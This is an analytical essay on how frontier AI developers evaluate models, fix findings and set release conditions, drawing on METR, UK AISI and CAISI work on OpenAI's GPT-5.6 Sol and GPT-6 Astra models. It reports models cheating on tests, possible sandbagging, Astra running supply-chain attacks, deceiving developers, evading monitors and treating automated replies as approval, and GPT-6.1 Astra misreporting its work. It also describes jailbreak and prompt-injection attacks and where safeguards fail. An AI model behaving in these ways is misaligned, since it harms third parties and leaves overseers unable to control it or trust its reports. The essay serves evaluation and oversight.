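Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cyberattacks, although the company protects against cyber misuse in other ways, such as the extra safeguards on Claude Fable 5. A result like the one from Zero Energy would be directly relevant to an OpenAI threshold, but Anthropic's staff would have to judge it outside its formal list of thresholds. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, so crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than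 the policy recommends.

OpenAI has no separate threshold for unwanted tendencies, but it does consider them once a model is capable enough. At the Critical cyber level, it requires protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI has no fixed duty to respond to a strong unwanted tendency in a model below the capability threshold.

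Separate thresholds also mean that one model can have different ratings for different capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capabilities, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. thezvi doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. GPT-6.2 Astra had shown more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A low score on a dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks it.

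### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was inconclusive about the model's capability but fairly clear about its behaviour. METR, an independent evaluator, gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer. METR then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* measures how steeply success falls and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

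A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its time horizon depends mostly on a small number of long ones. If the model cheats on several of those, the estimate depends largely on how evaluators score cheating. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a method that the task forbade.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which may understate what Sol can do because Sol might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives an estimate of more than 270 hours, which probably overstates Sol's skill at the tasks, since copying a hidden answer is easier than working it out. This higher estimate also depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

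Excluding the cheating attempts from the 71-hour estimate removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate's confidence interval therefore runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

None of these numbers alone would put Sol over an OpenAI threshold. The Critical level for self-improvement concerns the full automation of AI research, and a long horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence of that, so METR was right to base its conclusion about that level on other evidence. The right response to the capability result was to close the loopholes, add longer tasks and measure again.

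The cheating was itself a finding, and other testers saw similar behaviour. UK AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its cyber tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), though every model the institute tested cheated at least sometimes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for, but the rates remained low. METR cautioned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Even so, three organisations using different tests had seen Sol break limits, which was enough to require OpenAI to investigate the behaviour and warn users before release, whatever the true time horizon was.

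### UK AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's result for Astra, published on 28 September 2026, raises a different problem. The institute clearly observed dangerous behaviour, but in conditions that differ from ordinary use. It tested whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. The software was outside the scope of the security test the institute had set. Everything took place in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off.

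Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Unclear instructions could explain some of this. After UK AISI's July incident, OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the open internet, and the institute also listed this as a possible cause. In the Astra tests, the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

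The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. This shows a practical weakness in approval systems, because a request for permission protects people only if someone who understands the request answers it.

UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra may have attacked because it suspected that nothing was real, in which case it might behave better with real targets. But Transformer reports that the institute also warned of earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting against real systems. A model's belief that it is in a simulation therefore does little to protect the people whose systems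 it attacks.

The 29.2% figure does not predict how often Astra would attack anyone in normal use, where OpenAI's safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The comparison with Sol is more informative because both models faced the same kind of test, and Astra completed attacks more than four times as often. Some of that difference could come from Astra's greater skill, since a less capable model may try an attack and fail to finish it.

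OpenAI's own test results were much more favourable. In one test, based on the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their limits. It reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

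These results can all be accurate. Training may have fixed the failure OpenAI knew about but not a related one. UK AISI found past incidents useful for designing tests but warned that they do not reveal new kinds of failure. A developer that receives two such different results should explain the difference before release rather than publish only the better one.

The finding was serious enough to require a response because malicious code in widely used software can reach many organisations, and no human attacker had to ask for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on UK AISI's alignment evaluation, so OpenAI knew at least some of the results before launch. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. This was a relevant step, but OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed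 it to.

### When the result is inconclusive

Some people would argue that an inconclusive result should count against release. The developer controls much of the evidence because it decides which version outsiders test, how long they have and which internal records they see. If doubt always favoured release, a developer could benefit from giving testers less time or access. A mistaken release could also cause deaths, while an unnecessary delay costs money and keeps a useful product from people for some weeks.

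OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by scoring its attempts. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In November 2026 it also said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI may stop training or give up a release if the evidence falls short, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

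There are two good objections to a general rule. First, it could reward vague tests, because an evaluator that never defined a passing result could delay any model's release, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Second, METR's tasks were too short to measure Sol well, so under a strict rule every equally capable model would fail for the same reason, whether or not it was dangerous.

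The rule could also penalise developers for being open. OpenAI told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. A developer that disclosed less would have given METR fewer reasons for doubt, and one that refused testing would have no inconclusive result to explain.

Both objections are much weaker against a narrower rule. The rule should apply only to harms that are severe and hard to reverse. Before testing, the evaluator should write down which results would be reassuring, alarming or inconclusive. If the result is inconclusive, the evaluator should name the further test that would settle the question and say how long it will take. The delay should last no longer than that without a new reason. A developer that refuses outside testing should have to provide equally good evidence from another source, because otherwise refusing would be the easiest way to avoid the rule.

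Under this narrower rule, OpenAI could reasonably have released Sol, because other evidence suggested it was below the Critical level. Astra is a harder case. UK AISI did not know how often the model would attack real systems, but it had repeatedly seen the behaviour, so OpenAI could not fairly treat the finding as inconclusive. OpenAI needed evidence that its safeguards would stop such attacks in the released product.

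Competition remains a problem because a developer that waits for better evidence may lose customers to one that does not. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies would not suffer commercially. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reports that developers would first have to prove they can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI itself might struggle to meet this requirement, since it had found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitors in some tests.

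## What mitigation should involve and how it should be checked

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To judge whether its safeguards meet this standard, a developer should reproduce each finding, trace its cause and scope, choose a fix, test the fix, let the evaluator test again, record the remaining risk and set a review date, in that order.

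### Reproducing a finding and tracing its cause

To reproduce a finding, the developer needs the evaluator's exact prompts, settings and tools, and the number of attempts. A jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts will usually fail for an engineer who tries it once. The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, so a few failed attempts are a poor reason to dismiss a report.

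The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI responds to reported jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for users. Staff may check that the jailbreak is reproducible, confirm that the company's automated systems missed it, patch those systems, update the safety tests and decide whether the model needs retraining. Checking whether the automated systems missed the jailbreak shows which protection failed. If a filter blocked the model's dangerous answer before the user saw it, the model's training has a gap but the product still worked.

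The same bad output can have several causes, and each needs a different repair. A model may give dangerous chemistry advice because its training never covered that kind of request, because a filter misread the answer, or because the text reached the user by a route that no filter checks. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases recommends two kinds of experiment for unwanted tendencies. In ablation, researchers remove one ingredient of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. In resampling, they rerun the model many times to see how often it makes the same choice.

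The developer should then look for the same flaw in its other models, products and languages. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every further use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects. For example, if a model that cheats has graded its successor's work, repairing the first model does not fix the successor.

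*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI went through much of this process with a model it had trained for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures, did further work on the model's behaviour, and added monitoring that follows a whole task rather than one action at a time. It then restored access to a limited group. The new tests were especially useful because OpenAI can run them on every later model.

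### Choosing a fix

The table compares five kinds of fix. Most serious findings need more than one of them.

| Fix | What it can address | What it cannot do | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Harmful answers and unwanted tendencies | Guarantee good behaviour under new attacks or in new situations | Refusals of harmless requests, and sometimes worse results on other tasks |
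| Input and output classifiers | Jailbreaks and known kinds of dangerous content | Protect a stolen or published model, or catch harm that looks innocent | Blocked harmless requests and slower answers |
| Account checks and monitoring | Repeated or organised misuse | Prevent harm that needs only one answer or one short session | Less privacy, identity checks and mistaken bans |
| Limits on tools | Harm done through web access, code or other people's systems | Stop dangerous advice in text | Some useful tasks become slower or impossible |
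| Stronger protection of weights | Theft of a dangerous model | Prevent misuse through the product itself | Little direct cost, but slower research and less access for outside testers |

Training alone rarely gives enough protection against determined misuse. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give no detailed, actionable advice on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model by itself responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs, so about one in eight still needed another layer of protection. An older model, o4-mini, responded safely to 77.9%.

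For ChatGPT Agent, that layer was two classifiers. A fast program picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous. On a deliberately hard test set, the second classifier caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content and accepted more false alarms, which would sometimes block safe uses.

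In ordinary use, a classifier's false alarms can far outnumber its correct blocks because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Biologists and security researchers would be wrongly blocked most often because their ordinary work looks most like misuse. Developers still often try classifiers first, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, because adding one doesn't require retraining the model.

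A developer can loosen restrictions for some of these users after checking who they are. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), in April 2026 OpenAI was offering a widely available model with strong safeguards and a more permissive one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted defenders of computer networks. Safety then depends partly on the vetting and on how well those customers protect their accounts.

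Account monitoring works best against slow attacks. OpenAI expected that someone using ChatGPT Agent to make a biological weapon would have to keep questioning it for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice and ban the account. To test this, it sent two days of its own testers' traffic through its enforcement system, and staff reviewed and banned the testers' accounts. A cyberattack may take only hours, so a ban could come too late.

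Monitoring also has to be fast when the model itself may cause the harm. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to more of its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so nearly an hour can pass before anyone stops an agent. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and OpenAI's tighter security for research has also caused significant costs and delays.

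Limits on tools are useful where training has left a known weakness. ChatGPT Agent was vulnerable to prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other material the agent reads. In tests with its visual browser, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive data. An earlier OpenAI agent had resisted 75%. OpenAI restricted the network requests that the agent's code terminal could make and switched off its memory of past conversations. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent paused when the user stopped watching. These limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but an agent is much less useful when the user has to watch it work.

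Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans and could train away its refusals. A developer that finds a dangerous capability should therefore review its security, even if every safeguard in the product works perfectly.

### Testing the fix with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

A developer should test a fix on the version it plans to release, using the original attack, new variations of it and a set of harmless requests. The harmless requests are needed because a filter that blocks everything would pass the other two tests. During OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, PhD testers reported 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology.

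The evaluator should then test again, because it knows the attack better than the developer does and has no launch date to meet. The work of CAISI and UK AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025 provides two different examples of this retesting. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution.

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

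The flaws at first seemed harmless because of other protections. OpenAI says CAISI made that early judgement, while CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers did. CAISI then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A developer that closed the case after the first analysis would have left users exposed to this attack.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. This was the right speed for a product already in use, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gives no technical details and refers readers to the companies' posts for the security improvements that came from CAISI's work, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fixes worked.

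UK AISI did much more retesting. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many dangerous requests rather than one. It had advantages that real attackers would lack, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and accounts that OpenAI would not ban.

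By the launch of ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, UK AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. The first rounds used an older model, o3, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, which is a good reason to check the scope of every finding. OpenAI had patched all seven, but it launched the product before UK AISI had done the further testing planned for the updated system with the final set of patches.

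The testing continued through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. UK AISI also found configuration flaws that let malicious content pass in or out without triggering any moderation, which a test of the model alone would probably have missed.

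OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried. The institute had made successful attacks harder to carry out and easier to notice, but it had not shown that they were impossible.

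This kind of testing takes a lot of time and effort. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, and a government institute cannot spend four months on every model from every developer. It is reasonable to rely on the developer's own tests for small repairs. For a flaw that could lead to mass deaths, the evaluator should retest before release. For a flaw in a live product, the developer should patch first and arrange the retest straight afterwards. Without such a requirement, government testing could become the "checkbox exercise" that Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, warns against in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

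### What "blocked in 99% of tests" means

Suppose a developer repairs a safeguard and reports that it now blocks 99% of attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For 500 attempts, it is over 99%. To keep an attacker's chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the safeguard could let through only about one attempt in 2,000.

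A safeguard that blocks every attack in testing may still fail in use. If *n* independent tests produce no successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take nearly 6,000 tests with no successful attack.

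Some statistical methods can understate this uncertainty. For its capability tests of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts, and it warned that the intervals can be too narrow when a success rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, if all 20 attempts at a task fail, every resample also contains 20 failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the formula above gives an upper bound of about 14%.

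Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the tests resemble real attacks. An adaptive attacker, who changes tactics after each refusal, breaks both assumptions. The hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first because the attacker has learned which words trigger the filter. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the success rate may jump from 1% to nearly 100%. An average of 1% can also hide one kind of question that succeeds every time, and attackers will look for it.

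The assumptions can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. An attacker who repeats the same failed request 100 times may be little more likely to succeed than one who asks once. Account bans can stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt, though someone with many accounts can continue for longer.

Independence also matters for layers of protection. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 0.01% if their failures were unrelated, but a request that disguises a biology question as something else might fool both. FAR.AI, a private research organisation, spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned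 and used tools, which could become a single point of failure.

A block rate is still useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard on the same test. To show how well the safeguard would stop a real attacker, the developer should also report how much skill and how many hours a successful attack took, how many accounts the attacker would have lost, and whether the same method worked on other questions. UK AISI's conclusion about the final rounds in 2025 included some of this information, although OpenAI didn't publish the hours or the number of flags.

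### Recording the remaining risk

Some risk remains after any repair, and the developer should write it down before release, along with its reasons for accepting it. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Agent. It noted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak, that experts disagree about what counts as dangerous, and that users might combine harmless answers into something harmful. It also noted that dangerous text might appear briefly on screen before the system blocked the final answer.

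A written record lets outsiders check the reasoning, and one of OpenAI's reasons was weak. The company considered the risk from combined answers low partly because of an experiment with people who had no background in biology. They took a 60-minute quiz about making a biological agent or toxin, once with ChatGPT Agent and once without any AI model. Average scores on abrin, a poison, were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. This is fair evidence against a large benefit in an hour, but it provides little evidence about what someone could assemble over weeks or months, which was the danger OpenAI had described. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was not a perfect proxy for real conditions.

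The record should also give a review date and name the events that would bring it forward, such as a new jailbreak, a new tool or a more capable model. OpenAI promised to hold routine safety reviews after ChatGPT Agent's launch and to revisit its assumptions as conditions changed, but it gave no dates. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, praised the company's continuous monitoring and rapid response because safety "is not a one-time achievement". A review date also protects users, because without one, temporary limits can easily outlast the reason for them. OpenAI said it might later lift the agent's limits on memory and network access, for example.

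### What a safety case adds

A safety case connects test results, repairs and remaining risks in a single argument that a model is safe enough. Without that argument, a developer can document all three over hundreds of pages and still not show why the model is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

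A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT Agent roughly followed this structure. Its main claim was that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe biological harm. The smaller claims were that users could not get around the safeguards to obtain dangerous help, that the company would catch anyone who did before they caused severe harm, and that its security would help prevent the theft of an unprotected version of the model.

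Setting out the argument this way shows what it depends on. The second of OpenAI's smaller claims holds only if making a weapon takes much longer than detecting the user. If a later model reduced the work from months to days, the claim would fail, even though every test of the monitoring system might give the same score as before. A good safety case would show reviewers where to look for this problem, which a list of test scores would not reveal.

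Under OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the documents for each reinforcement learning run would cover how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. For example, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter. They should also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block the run if the model exceeds that limit.

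The most useful part of the proposal may be the dissent report. After the training team finishes its safety case, someone from another team looks for gaps and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Auditors would also get enough access to check the case, and the company would have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it. The safety case can therefore fail after approval, whereas a system card usually describes a model at launch.

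The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or public release. By November, however, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews for internal use and public release. It acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow down releases.

One objection is that a safety case can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about this reliance on lists of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He is right about this, because a blocked attempt to escape a test environment still shows that the model will try, and the next model may be better at it.

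Another objection is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. A team with a launch date can select favourable evidence without lying, and a long, well-organised document may persuade reviewers who lack the time to check it. The dissent report helps, but its author works for the same company. Outside evaluators would be better placed to challenge the case if they can see the evidence behind it.

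It is also doubtful whether the method suits AI. Engineers can measure how often a valve or a sensor fails and then calculate the risk for a whole plant. Nobody can do this for a model's behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that each new level of capability brings new complexity. Evidence from one model may therefore not apply to the next. However, David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, argues that AI developers should learn redundancy and planning from nuclear engineering and aviation. In an essay described in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he criticises the company for fixing problems only after they emerge. His examples include a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

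These objections are good reasons not to treat a finished safety case as proof of safety, but they don't justify relying on test scores alone. If a developer's case depends on being able to switch off an agent, a reviewer can ask for evidence that the switch works and reject the case without it. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's full list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks carrying it out would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

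## Release conditions and who decides whether they are met

Once a developer has fixed what it can and recorded the remaining risk, it has to decide who may use the model and for what. It has several choices besides releasing the model to everyone or cancelling it.

| Outcome | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release with ordinary protections | Tests found no serious new danger | The tests may have missed one |
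| Release with added safeguards | The danger is real, but tested protections reduce it enough | Every user can look for a way past the protections |
| Staged release | The remaining doubts concern real use, which a small group can reveal | A small, friendly group may never try what an attacker would |
| Vetted users only | A dangerous function has important legitimate uses, such as finding software flaws | Vetting mistakes and stolen accounts |
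| Delay | A specific repair or test needs more time | It can drag on if nobody has said what would end it |
| Internal use only | The developer needs to study the model or use it for research | Staff and AI agents inside the company can still cause harm |
| Cancellation | No practical repair lowers the risk enough | The same flaw may return in the next model |

Developers can combine these outcomes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A staged release lowers the risk only if someone makes a new decision before each stage, based on what the last stage revealed, instead of following a schedule fixed in advance.

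### What a usable condition contains

A usable release condition specifies the evidence required, who verifies that evidence, which users the condition covers, and what would cause permission to be withdrawn. "Release the model when its safeguards are good enough" is a poor condition because two honest people could disagree about whether the developer has met it.

Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Its developer could promise to release it to ordinary customers once UK AISI has attacked the final version for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The developer could also promise to suspend access if anyone later finds one that it cannot block within two days. These numbers are illustrative, but an outsider could check whether the developer had kept both promises.

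The required evidence should include a pass mark. Before launching Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the announcement gave no minimum rate for release, so readers could not tell whether 80% would also have been enough.

Developers should also specify which product each condition covers, because the same model can have different protections in different products. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops. Evidence that the monitor works in the API therefore doesn't show that it works in ChatGPT, where a careless user could approve a harmful action.

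Withdrawal is easier to enforce if developers agree beforehand how serious a new flaw must be to trigger it. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. A developer could promise to restrict access whenever a jailbreak reaches a certain rating.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In June 2026, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The term refers to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose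 cyber abilities had already worried US officials.

OpenAI's tests put GPT‑5.6 Sol below the Critical cyber level. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way of using a model and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But it objected to making government access decisions the "long-term default", arguing in part that they keep the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

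*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that it was unclear what made a customer eligible.

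CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but does not specify the changes. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials involved included the commerce and treasury secretaries.

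OpenAI and the White House disagreed about who had made the decision. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official was right about the law, since the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department had used export controls the same month to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as more than advice.

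The preview had an outside tester and a limited group of users, but the public never learned what result would end it. If CAISI had found a serious flaw on the twelfth day, nobody outside the talks could have known whether OpenAI had to fix it before the launch.

### The two Astra models

OpenAI decided to slow down on GPT-6 Astra because of its own tests. On 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in which it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

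OpenAI then gathered stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean the model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

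On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. On 3 September OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and customers of Daybreak Blue, which serves network defenders, would get them next.

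Restricting the dangerous functions let most customers use the model for ordinary work, but it required OpenAI's safeguards to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement did not say what test results it would require before giving more defenders access.

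On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and in some tests the model misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user.

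The model had also improved at finishing tasks without stopping early. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This trade-off helps explain the cancellation. A filter on users' requests would not have made the model honest about its own work, and users who trusted a false report would not have known that anything needed correcting.

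OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the rest of the GPT-6 line. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the cause of the problem and keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation set it back much less than abandoning the line would have.

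### Anthropic's hold on new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both statements appear in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

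Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, as Scripps News explains. Johnson's article wrongly applies the six weeks to the release pause. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the pretraining delay and that Anthropic could extend it. The company used the time to protect model weights better and improve its alignment work. It was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

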